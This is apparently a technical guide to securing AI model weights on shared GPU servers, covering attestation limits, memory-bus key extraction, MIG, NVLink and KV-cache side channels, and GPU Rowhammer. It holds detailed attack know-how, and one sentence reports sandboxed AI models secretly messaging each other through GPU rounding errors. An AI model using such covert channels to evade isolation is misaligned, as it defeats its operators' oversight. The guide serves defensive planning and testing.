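A passing attestation report shows which software started but doesn't show whether that software has flaws. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a single event at startup. The report remains valid even if a customer exploits a bug in the serving software an hour later.

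The key server also has to send the key to the right program. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Kubernetes administrator can often open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. Its system therefore measures the application as well as the virtual machine, gives keys only to the application, and disables the functions that would let an administrator dump the application's memory. Without similar protections, whoever runs the provider's Kubernetes service could still get in, even if the company had kept out the provider's hypervisor.

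A common format for release conditions is beginning to appear. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, in which a model's owner signs a list of conditions a machine must meet before it gets the key. The confidential computing company OPAQUE released it in September as a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100, but the 91 public tests use made-up evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. Passing them shows that a product's logic works, but a buyer still needs to test the product on the actual server.

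### Encrypted staging buffers

The GPU can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary host memory that both can reach. To send weights to the GPU, the driver encrypts them in private memory and puts the encrypted data in the buffer. The GPU copies it by DMA, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. The process is reversed for results.

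Each encrypted message carries a tag computed from its contents and the key, so if the host changes even one bit, the receiver's check of the tag fails. The sender and receiver each keep a count of messages and use it in computing the tag. If the host records message 7 and resends it when the GPU is due to receive message 12, the GPU computes the tag with 12 and the tags don't match. The count also feeds into the encryption, so identical data looks different each time it is sent.

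The host can still learn some things, because Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU but leaves the surrounding bookkeeping readable, such as the positions of commands in the queue. A hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing this bookkeeping. The signals that indicate when the GPU has finished erasing memory were unprotected too. The company should therefore have its own program overwrite the weights before it shuts down the virtual machine, rather than rely only on the driver's cleanup. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, but they couldn't assess how ordinary GPU programs move their data because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed-source.

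### GPU memory is fenced off, not encrypted

The GPU's in-package memory holds weights, prompts and the KV cache unencrypted. Access rules protect it. The host can't address the protected region, and a compute unit working there can't reach memory outside it. Descriptions of the technology are often unclear about this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, whereas Gu and colleagues and Yin and Wang explain that it doesn't. The second account is better supported because it rests on a detailed study of the mechanism, while Asad and Grunseid set out to measure only speed.

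NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the memory inside, because doing so would probably destroy the chip. This reasoning doesn't obviously apply to the RTX PRO 6000, which supports confidential mode but has its memory chips on the circuit board, outside the GPU's package. Buyers should ask NVIDIA what protects data moving between the GPU and those chips.

Because GPU memory is readable, the example server still needs its full handover procedure in confidential mode.

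### Choosing a mode

| Mode | What one confidential virtual machine gets | Traffic between GPUs | Other tenants on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU (Hopper and Blackwell) | One whole GPU | None over NVLink | Possible, on other GPUs |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | All eight GPUs and all four switches | Not encrypted | None |
| Multiple GPUs (Blackwell) | One, two, four or eight whole GPUs | Encrypted | Possible, in other NVLink partitions |

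NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption on Hopper for speed. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode suits the example server, which must host two confidential virtual machines with four GPUs each. However, neither tenant can verify how the provider has programmed the NVLink switches.

The technical documents don't support the suggestion in NVIDIA's marketing that MIG partitions can be confidential. NVIDIA's MIG page advertises up to seven instances on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, each isolated "with confidential computing at the hardware and hypervisor level". But Nertney and Mandakolathur list only modes that assign whole GPUs, and NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the same kind of configuration. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that an earlier white paper showed several confidential tenants on one GPU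 but the newer one doesn't. Another user thought the hardware might support it but hadn't tried it. Operators should treat confidential MIG as unavailable until NVIDIA lists it as a supported configuration and they have seen it pass attestation.

NVIDIA now offers Confidential Bare Metal, in which a model's owner controls a dedicated machine and the provider stays outside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA announced support for existing Grace Blackwell systems on October 21, 2026. According to Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, tenants have to build and secure the host's operating system and all other software themselves. A large AI laboratory can do that, but a smaller company may be safer with a confidential virtual machine that many others have tested.

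### What encryption costs a deployed model

Encrypting and attesting a workload barely slows computation inside the GPU. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of their normal speed, but transfers from the CPU to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second. The slowdown therefore depends on how often a workload moves data between the CPU and the GPU.

| Workload on a B300 | Normal | Confidential | Change |
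|---|---|---|---|
| Light, steady traffic to a 120-billion-parameter model | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
| 27-billion-parameter model | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13.0% |
| 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | −24.7% |
| 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −27.6% |
| First token after restoring a KV cache from host memory | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

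A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, and choosing them causes more small transfers. These results also come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the decimals.

Most of this loss comes from software designed for transfers with little overhead. vLLM, a popular serving program, normally copies out one step's tokens while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode those copies run one at a time, so the program incurs the overhead of overlapping the work without getting the speedup. Turning the overlap off raised one model's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Yin and Wang note that this is within about 1% of the unencrypted result with the same setting. But an operator without encryption would leave the overlap on and get 4,522, so the practical loss shrank from 21% to 9%.

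Asad and Grunseid got closer to zero on a server with eight B200s. They traced much of the cost to the commands that the CPU sends to start each small piece of GPU work. Encryption raises the price of one command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, each step needed about 185 commands:

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. If the software records a whole sequence of commands and submits it as one, nearly all of this increase disappears. With that change and a separate thread for copying out tokens, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost less than 1% of its performance in most tests. A smaller model had lost 34% to 39% on standard software without the separate thread.

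Encrypting NVLink also slows models that span several GPUs. In most tests, it reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10% to 18%. When generating long answers, a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the loss was about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens but 14% for answers of 256, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt. The small model that screens users' prompts on the example server gives very short answers, so the company should keep it on a single GPU.

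Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so like Yin and Wang they have a commercial interest in reporting small losses. But both pairs published their bad results along with the good ones and explain the difference. Schambach and colleagues measured much larger losses for a small model on an H200, from 63% for single requests to 35% for batches of 64. A company should plan for a loss of a few percent only after it has measured its own software, and for a loss of a third or more if it can't change the defaults.

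### Loading weights

Yin and Wang also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Encryption was on for both measurements, so the difference doesn't reflect encryption overhead. About 90% of the reduction came from replacing the default loading program with a faster existing one, which brought the time down to 36 seconds. The rest came from spreading the encrypted transfers over eight workers that were set up in advance.

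This matters for the example server because its GPUs are reassigned twice a day. Filling 180 GB of GPU memory takes 18 seconds at 10 GB per second, compared with a little over 3 seconds at normal speed. The extra 15 seconds are easily acceptable in a nightly handover but would rule out lending a GPU for a minute at a time.

### Training, and the problem of several servers

Training pays more than serving because GPUs exchange gradients and partial results at every step. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s:

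| Model and number format | Normal step | Confidential step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The paper attributes all of the extra time to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which better software can't remove. It recommends 16-bit arithmetic for confidential training because the 8-bit run slowed down the most.

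The example job faces a worse problem because it spans several servers. A network card normally reads gradients directly from GPU memory by RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go from the GPU to the CPU through a staging buffer, across the network, and through another staging buffer to the receiving GPU. At about 10 GB per second, that path has at most a fifth of the capacity of a 400-gigabit network card. If each GPU had to send 20 GB of gradients, the transfer would take at least 2 seconds instead of 0.4. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers, so the 11% to 13% in their table is a minimum for this job and may be far too low. The fastest methods of sending new weights to rollout workers also write directly into GPU memory, so they would have to use staging buffers too.

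The company can avoid this by keeping the whole job on a single encrypted NVLink fabric, such as the one in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, which has ample memory for 1 TB of weights. If the job has to span ordinary servers, the company should run a trial across at least two of them before signing a contract.

### Trusted device links

TDISP, the protocol for bringing PCIe devices into the protected environment, would make the staging buffer unnecessary. Once the CPU has checked the GPU's identity and firmware, the GPU could read the virtual machine's private memory directly, while hardware at each end encrypts traffic on the PCIe link. If the network card supported the protocol too, gradients could again go straight from GPU memory to the network.

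Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU has to support TDISP too. Blackwell's hardware is designed for TDISP, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux added its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet shipping for their setup. A buyer who sees TDISP on a data sheet should ask for a working demonstration with the exact CPU, GPU, firmware and driver.

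Direct access also requires more trust in the device. With staging buffers, a GPU with malicious firmware can read only what the driver puts in the buffer. With TDISP, it could read any private memory the virtual machine has opened to it, so checking its firmware becomes more important.

### A protected workload can still send data out

Confidential mode protects the workload from the provider, but it doesn't restrict what the workload does. A compromised package in the fine-tuning job could still read the decrypted weights and send them to any address the network allows. The provider's monitoring would help less than usual, because the provider can count outgoing encrypted packets but can't inspect the memory of the program that sent them.

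The same is true of a deployed model whose serving software has a flaw. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists several things that its confidential containers don't cover, including application flaws, attacks on availability, and the security of networks and storage outside the protected environment. The company running the workload therefore still needs its network rules and its caps on outgoing traffic. It should also keep its own logs inside the virtual machine and send them to storage that the provider can't alter.

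### Physical attacks on the CPU's memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which showed that encrypted server memory is not safe from someone who can observe the memory's connections. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestation reports on fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025).

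The weakness is in how the CPUs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize repeated values. Encryption between the CPU and the GPU avoids this by including the message count. According to SecurityWeek, two attacks disclosed shortly before *TEE.fail*, WireTap and Battering RAM, also targeted the memory's connections but worked only on older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* extended the threat to DDR5, which current servers use.

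As a result, GPU attestation fails even if no one extracts a key from the GPU. The key server relies on the CPU's report to confirm that a genuine confidential virtual machine controls the GPU. With a stolen CPU key, an attacker can sign a false report for an ordinary virtual machine. The researchers showed they could run AI workloads without protection while appearing to satisfy NVIDIA's attestation. The key server would then send the key that decrypts the weights to a machine whose memory the attacker can read.

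Intel (2025) replied that the work didn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur lists protection against devices that tap PCIe or DDR memory as a goal of NVIDIA's confidential mode, but that mode depends on CPUs whose makers don't promise that protection. The problem was still open in September 2026, when OPAQUE launched its standard for releasing weights. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from an authorized key or one an attacker had already extracted, and that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this.

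The attack requires physical access to a server, so a technician at the cloud provider could use it, but a remote administrator or a customer who has only escaped from a container could not. The example company had listed the provider's staff as attackers who must not read its weights, and confidential mode alone can't meet that requirement.

The company can narrow the risk by keeping its own list of approved CPUs and GPUs. A key stolen from any other server would then be useless, so an attacker would have to open one of the listed machines. The contract should require locked racks, cameras, two people for any repair, and notice to the company whenever someone opens a server. The company should then take that machine off its list until someone it trusts has inspected the memory slots. For weights valuable enough to attract a state's intelligence service, the company should use a building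 where it controls who gets in.

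## Testing partitions for information leaks

Encryption stops the host from reading a workload's data, and partitions stop a neighbor from addressing it. Neither hides how long the workload's operations take or how often it starts them, and a neighbor may be able to measure both through hardware it still shares with the workload.

An attacker can exploit this in two ways. In a side channel, the victim doesn't cooperate, so the attacker learns only what the victim's normal activity reveals. In a covert channel, a sender inside the protected workload deliberately varies its activity so that a receiver in another partition can read a message. On the example server, a customer who worked out from timing which kind of model the fine-tuning job was training would be using a side channel. A compromised package inside the job that signaled a stolen key to the serving workload would be using a covert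 channel. The company's network rules wouldn't stop that signal, because it wouldn't travel over the network.

### Finding a shared resource

A tester runs a quiet program in one partition and a busy program in another, then changes what the busy program does. If the isolation is complete, the quiet program's measurements should not change.

Gu and colleagues tested MIG this way on an H100. Their quiet program only counted in a loop, so it should have barely used the L2 cache. NVIDIA's profiling tool recorded about 2,000 cache requests while the other instance was idle, but about 43,000 while a program there repeatedly launched kernels. Ordinary reads and writes in the other instance did not increase the count in this way. Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers, which make a program finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. A barrier in one instance apparently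 triggers work in every instance's part of the cache.

The profiler result didn't yet prove that a tenant could exploit the effect, because the profiler usually needs administrator rights. The researchers then looked for a timing difference that any program could measure. The neighbor's kernel launches slowed reads by less than 1% on average. For ordinary reads, the individual times with and without the neighbor overlapped too much to be useful, but they separated clearly for one rarer kind of read. Testers should likewise start with the profiler, which can reveal a faint effect and what to time, and then run a timing test to check whether an unprivileged tenant could detect it.

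Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied NVIDIA's GH200, which counts how often the GPU uses data in the host's memory and moves heavily used data into the GPU's own memory. They measured how many other pages a second program had to use before the GPU lost the first program's count. It took about 360 to 380 pages, whether the programs were in separate MIG instances or MIG was off. The matching results are strong evidence that MIG doesn't divide the counters at all.

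### Turning interference into a leakage rate

The tester next builds a covert channel, because it gives control of both ends. One program sends a long string of random bits, and the tester compares it with what the other program receives. The raw transmission rate overstates the leak, since some bits arrive wrong. Channel capacity corrects for this:

capacity = raw rate × (1 − H(e))

Here e is the bit error rate, the fraction of bits that arrive wrong. H is binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the receiver still is about each bit:

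H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With no errors, H is 0 and every bit counts toward the capacity. If half the bits are wrong, H is 1 and the capacity is 0, because the receiver could do just as well by guessing at random.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues' GH200 channel sent 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors:

H(0.015) ≈ 0.015 × 6.06 + 0.985 × 0.022 ≈ 0.112

capacity ≈ 8,500 × (1 − 0.112) ≈ 7,500 bit/s

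Correcting for errors can change which of two leaks is worse. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) sent data between GPUs over NVLink at 70.59 kbit/s with 4.78% errors on one system, and at 60.71 kbit/s with 1.86% errors on another. The corrected capacities are about 51 and 53 kbit/s, so the channel with the lower raw rate leaks slightly more.

The formula assumes that each bit is equally likely to flip, independently of the others. Both research groups also counted missing and extra bits as errors, so these capacities are approximate.

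A tester who finds no channel should report the largest leak that the test could have missed, which depends on how long the test ran. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 bits at 8,500 bits per second, which takes just over a second, and exactly half arrive wrong. Chance can easily shift the measured error rate by one percentage point, so the true rate might be 49%. The capacity would then be about 2.5 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in under two minutes. An hour-long test with the same result would rule out anything faster than about one bit every 20 minutes, at which rate the key would take nearly four days to leak.

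### Leaks between MIG instances

In 2023, researchers had already shown that MIG instances on NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs shared a cache of address translations, called a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). An attacker could use it to identify a victim's neural network, but only while the model was loading. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says it fixed this in Hopper, its next generation of GPUs.

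The two later studies both used Hopper GPUs, so they found different gaps.

| | Gu and colleagues | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | H100 | GH200 |
| What MIG didn't separate | The effects of memory barriers | Counters for use of host memory, and the driver |
| Covert channel | 1.57 kbit/s capacity | 8.5 kbit/s raw, with 1.5% errors |
| Identifying one of 20 language models | 94.3% F1 score | 93.7% F1 score |
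| Estimating text length | Exact output length 97.4% of the time | Total tokens within 4.6 on average |

The F1 score combines how often the attacker is right when naming a model with how often the attacker recognizes that model when it is running. Random guessing among 20 models would score about 5%.

In both attacks, the attacker first records many runs of each candidate model and trains a classifier on the recordings, so the classifier can recognize only those models. An unreleased model wouldn't be among them, though the classifier might match it to a public model with a similar design. The classifier may also need training on hardware set up like the victim's. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained theirs on one cloud's GH200 and tested it on another's, it was 72% accurate.

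The length estimates depend on a batch size of one, meaning the model answers one request at a time. When a server processed several requests together, Gu and colleagues could see that answers of certain lengths had finished but couldn't tell which prompt each belonged to. They argue that small batches are common on MIG because operators use it for lightly loaded models. A busy public service is less exposed. Both length tests used small models, with about 1 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues' 97.4% figure covers answers of 30 to 100 tokens, and the other study's estimate is based on 20 prompts.

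Results from one GPU generation don't always hold for another. On the older A100 and A30, Gu and colleagues' covert channel still worked, but the side channel didn't, because launching a kernel on those chips doesn't trigger the barriers. The results were the same on every driver version they tested. An auditor should repeat these tests when the operator buys a new kind of GPU, even if the configuration stays the same.

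Nazaraliyev and colleagues found a second leak on the GH200, in the driver that MIG tenants in containers share. One tenant's activity delays the driver's work for another. Tenants could use these delays to send data at 8,100 bit/s with 4% errors, but this succeeded in only about half of the runs. The researchers also used the delays as a side channel to identify which of 25 CPU benchmark programs a neighbor was running, with an F1 score of up to 89%, although those programs didn't use the GPU.

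NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It said that the leakage is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attacker and victim don't need to share a physical NVLink connection, because contention in the driver is enough. NVIDIA's argument about NVLink sharing therefore doesn't address the attack they demonstrated. Its argument about coarse-grained leakage is fair for the side channel, which revealed a model's identity and approximate text lengths but no text. That argument is much weaker for the covert channel, where the sender chooses what to leak.

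### Virtual GPUs and time slices

Separate virtual machines don't necessarily prevent these leaks, even when they take turns on the GPU. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) gave two virtual machines time-sliced shares of an NVIDIA A10, in a configuration modeled on one that Microsoft rents out. Each machine left traces in the translation cache that the other could detect on its next turn. The attacker used these traces to identify, with 91% accuracy, which of 100 websites the victim was viewing.

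The researchers trained their classifier on a different virtual machine from the victim's, which makes the result more realistic than one from a single machine. Accuracy ranged from 100% for 44 of the sites to 45% for the worst two. The victims were virtual desktops, so the experiment doesn't show how much a deployed language model would reveal. NVIDIA decided that the issue wasn't a bug, but said newer GPUs would isolate the translation cache better.

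The length of each turn can also leak information. Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), timed a program that did almost nothing. When the GPU paused it to give another program a turn, the delay showed how long that turn lasted. The pattern of turns revealed which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbor was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4% on three consumer graphics cards. The attack worked nearly as well when the victim trained on images the attacker had never used.

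This is the closest published match to a customer spying on a training job, but the conditions favored the attacker. When other programs also used the GPU, the F1 score averaged 74%. It fell to 50% in the worst case, when the amount of background activity had changed since the attacker trained the classifier. NVIDIA told the researchers that removing such leaks would significantly reduce performance, and recommended MIG or confidential computing for sensitive work. MIG is a reasonable defense against this attack because each instance has its own compute units, but it would replace the time-slicing leak with the smaller set of MIG leaks described above.

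### Leaks over NVLink

An attacker on a different GPU may still share a link with the victim. Zhang and colleagues identified which of 18 scientific and machine learning programs was using NVLink, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%. On one of the two systems tested, that result needed traffic counters as well as timing. Accuracy fell as the victim spread its work over more GPUs. With eight GPUs in Google's cloud, timing alone gave 73%.

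The researchers found a more surprising leak between virtual machines that had separate GPUs and didn't communicate. The traffic counters on the attacker's GPU changed in step with the victim's NVLink traffic, even though that traffic used other links. This let the attacker identify which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%. NVIDIA had issued a driver update that can restrict the counters, but a tenant with its own virtual machine can often install an older driver.

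The researchers created both virtual machines inside a single server they had rented, so they showed that the hardware can leak information across virtual machines, but not that Google had exposed different customers to this leak. They tested only the P100 and V100, which date from NVLink's first two generations, and left NVSwitch for future work. Their results therefore don't show whether the example server's NVSwitches have the same leak.

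### Leaks between users of one deployed model

Hardware partitions can't stop leaks inside the serving software. Many servers keep the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way, so the second answer begins sooner. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes attacks that use these timing differences to reconstruct other users' prompts. These attacks are more serious for users than the GPU side channels above because they recover text.

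The direct fix is to give each customer a separate cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for three kinds of attack with this fix. This follows from the design, because one customer's request can never match another's entry. Clearing the cache between sessions left one attack with a 19.5% success rate. Adding random delays almost eliminated that attack but did nothing against another that only required finding out whether an entry was in the cache.

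Separate caches reduce capacity because the server has to process common text again for each customer. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, *Mirage* (2026) found that separate caches limited the server to about 14 requests per second. Its method, which keeps the shared cache and delays some answers to hide reuse, handled about 1.6 times as many requests. But the test delayed only the 5% of traffic marked as sensitive, so the protection depends on someone marking the right requests. A company whose customers send confidential documents should use separate caches and pay for the extra GPUs.

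Models can also use a shared server as a covert channel. *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors* (Downing, 2026) reports that two models exchanged messages through an inference server without a network or shared files, and that the server's software has fixes that are off by default.

### How much an attacker could steal

The next table shows how long each covert channel would take to leak each secret, calculated as the secret's size divided by the channel's rate. The 200 MB row represents a job that trained only a small set of added weights.

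| Secret | MIG on H100 (1.57 kbit/s) | MIG on GH200 (8.5 kbit/s) | NVLink on V100 (70.59 kbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 0.16 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 200 MB of added weights | 12 days | 2.2 days | 6.3 hours |
| 1 TB of weights | 160 years | 30 years | 3.6 years |

The last two columns use raw rates. Correcting for errors would add about an eighth to the GH200 times and more than a third to the NVLink times.

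Stealing a large model through a single channel is therefore impractical. An attacker who shrank the weights to a sixteenth of their size would still need almost two years to send them on the GH200. With a sender and receiver on each of 1,000 GPUs, an attacker could send 1 TB in 11 days, but someone with that much access would probably have faster ways to get the data out.

No realistic reduction in these leak rates would protect a 256-bit key, but a stolen key does little harm if the thief can't get the encrypted files. The company should keep the storage area for unreleased weights closed to the serving workload, as its network rules already do, and replace keys often so that a leaked one soon stops working.

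All these times assume that the attacker has already put a sender inside the protected workload. An outside observer can't steal weights or keys at the same rates, because a training job doesn't normally vary its activity to encode them. In the GPU and NVLink side-channel experiments, the attacker learned which program, model or website the victim was using, or how much text a model had processed. A competitor might still learn what kind of model a company is training, and Gu and colleagues note that a long input with a short output suggests a summary. For most operators, these leaks are much less harmful than losing the weights or the text of prompts.

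### Comparing defenses

| Defense | What it does | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A whole GPU per tenant | Removes shared GPU caches, counters and time slices | Idle capacity; the links and the host still connect the tenants |
| Hardware partitions for translation caches and counters | Stops one tenant's activity from affecting another's entries | Needs new chips |
| Clearing the translation cache after every time slice | Removes the traces that Jin and colleagues read | Every program has to look up its addresses again on each turn |
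| Equal time slices | Hides how long a neighbor needed the GPU | One tenant can't use another's spare time; the translation cache still leaks |
| Decoy activity | Makes the victim's pattern harder to read | Slows the victim, or uses a second partition |
| Fewer, longer kernels | Gives the attacker fewer events to time | Major software changes, which closed libraries may prevent |
| Coarser clocks and restricted counters | Makes measurement harder | Attackers can build other clocks, and ordinary users lose useful tools |
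| Detection | Lets the operator move or stop a suspicious tenant | Quiet attacks may not trigger it |

Defenses that only weaken the signal tend to leave some of it. Running two extra workloads on Gu and colleagues' H100 cut the covert channel's capacity from 1.57 to 0.77 kbit/s, but that is still enough to send a 256-bit key in a third of a second. When Zhang and colleagues limited the NVLink counters to one reading per second, they could still identify the animated character with an F1 score of over 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. Without any counters, they estimated the traffic from timing and scored over 83%.

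Attacks are also hard to detect. Many detectors look for heavy use of shared hardware, but Kim and colleagues' program was almost idle. Nazaraliyev and colleagues write that existing GPU detectors rely on performance counters that MIG divides between instances, so a detector in one instance probably wouldn't detect an attacker in another. They suggest monitoring from the host instead. Jin and colleagues propose that tenants watch for unusual misses in the translation cache and pause or move their work when they see them.

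Clearing the translation cache would fully stop the attack on virtual GPUs, but only NVIDIA can add that feature because the software is closed. Clearing it may also slow ordinary workloads too much, since Jin and colleagues found that turns last only a few milliseconds. Equal time slices are easier to get because the scheduler for NVIDIA's virtual GPUs already offers them, though its default setting lets turns vary in length.

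Operators should choose a defense based on whether they are worried that something inside the protected workload will deliberately send data out. If they aren't, larger batches and ordinary noise from other programs may be enough to make the side channels not worth exploiting. If they are, they should remove the shared hardware, because even a very weak channel can leak a key.

### Leaks to test for on the example server

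Giving the fine-tuning job and the deployed model separate virtual machines and whole GPUs rules out most of these attacks, but the two workloads still share the host's CPUs, PCIe switches and NVSwitches. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* notes that earlier attacks recovered sensitive data across virtual machines by monitoring CPU caches. Gu and colleagues also cite side channels that use contention on the PCIe bus, and training is more exposed to these than serving because it moves more data across the bus.

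| Shared component | What the provider should do | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | Give each virtual machine its own physical CPU and the memory attached to it | Whether activity on one CPU changes timing on the other |
| PCIe switches | Put the two groups of GPUs under different switches, if the server's wiring allows it | Whether transfers to GPUs 4–7 slow transfers to GPUs 0–3 |
| NVSwitches | Block tenants' access to traffic counters, even with an old driver | Whether either group can detect the other's traffic through timing or counters |

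The provider should run each test for at least an hour, with a sender in the fine-tuning job's virtual machine and a receiver in the serving one. It should give the company the error rates and the largest capacity the test could have missed. If a test finds a working channel that the provider can't close, the company should move the fine-tuning job to its own server, since a compromised package could use even a slow channel to send out the job's keys.

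## Protecting memory against induced bit flips

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data it has no permission to write, whereas the leaks in the previous section reveal a neighbor's activity. The attacker repeatedly accesses memory it is allowed to use, so page tables can't prevent the attack.

### How repeated access flips a bit

DRAM, the main memory of both CPUs and GPUs, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row regularly, once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory on many workstation and desktop GPUs. Opening a row also makes the cells in neighboring rows leak slightly faster. If a program opens one row enough times between refreshes, a bit in a neighboring row can flip.

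Inducing bit flips has become easier as memory cells have shrunk. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite about 139,000 row openings to flip a bit in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. On the GPUs they tested, a typical vulnerable cell flipped after about 11,000 openings. Memory makers have added a defense that monitors for heavily used rows and gives their neighbors an extra refresh, but it can track only a limited number of rows, and every attack described below got past it.

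The damage from a bit flip depends on which data the bit belongs to. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes a weight of 0.5 to 32,768, which can ruin a model's answers, but a flip in a page table can do much more damage.

In the page-table example from the first section, the training job's entry for page 5 points to physical page 812, or 1100101100 in binary. If the second bit from the left flips, the entry becomes 1000101100, which is 556. The translation circuit, still working as designed, then sends the job to physical page 556 and reports no fault, because the entry still looks valid.

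If page 556 belongs to the deployed model, the job can read that one page of the model's data. If page 556 holds part of the job's own page table, the job can write itself new entries. It could add one for page 97, which holds the deployed model's data, and then one for every other page on the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory chips as tenants' data. The driver normally stores the two far apart, but researchers found ways to make it place them side by side.

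### From wrong answers to the host's memory

Rowhammer research had concentrated on CPU memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that GPU memory was vulnerable too. The researchers hammered the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card, for more than a day and produced eight flips in four banks, or sections, which suggested that GPU memory was fairly resistant. They still cut the accuracy of other users' models by up to 80% by flipping bits in them. The attack could damage data but not steal it.

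Two 2026 papers overturned both of those conclusions. On one A6000, Hu and colleagues produced about 95 flips per bank, compared with fewer than three using GPUHammer's method on the same card. They also flipped bits on 16 of the 17 A6000s they tested, so the first result wasn't due to one faulty card. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found more than 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a popular desktop card.

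Both groups used bit flips in GPU page tables to gain control of all the GPU's memory. A GPU's page table can also point to host memory, so they could then read and write host memory too. Hu and colleagues' attack took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials, once they had found a suitable flip. Both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

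### Data that the driver trusted

The Toronto group that wrote *GPUHammer* also developed GPUBreach, the attack described earlier that took over a host with the IOMMU on. GPUBreach used host memory that the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to, including queues where a management processor on the GPU leaves messages for the driver. The driver treats these messages as reliable because only NVIDIA's firmware is supposed to write them, but an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can also write to the queues.

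Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used such data without checking it. In the most serious case, the driver accepted a message's stated length without checking that the message would fit in its buffer. The excess overwrote other data in the host's kernel, which an ordinary user could exploit to gain administrator access to the host.

This flaw is separate from Rowhammer, so an attacker who took over a GPU by another method, such as malicious firmware, could reach the host in the same way. The researchers found the flaw in every driver version they tried, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They also confirmed it on an L4, a server GPU, by simulating the bit flips they couldn't produce there.

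The proposed fix is for the driver to treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted. The driver would first copy each message to memory the GPU can't reach, so that the GPU can't change the message after it is checked. It would then check the lengths and positions in the copy before using it. Operators should ask NVIDIA which driver version makes these checks. The fix would protect the host but not the other tenants on the GPU. In the same study, the attacker stole encryption keys and a language model's weights from GPU memory. The attacker also cut image models' accuracy to zero by changing one instruction in NVIDIA's math library, leaving the models' weights intact.

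### Why error correction can fail

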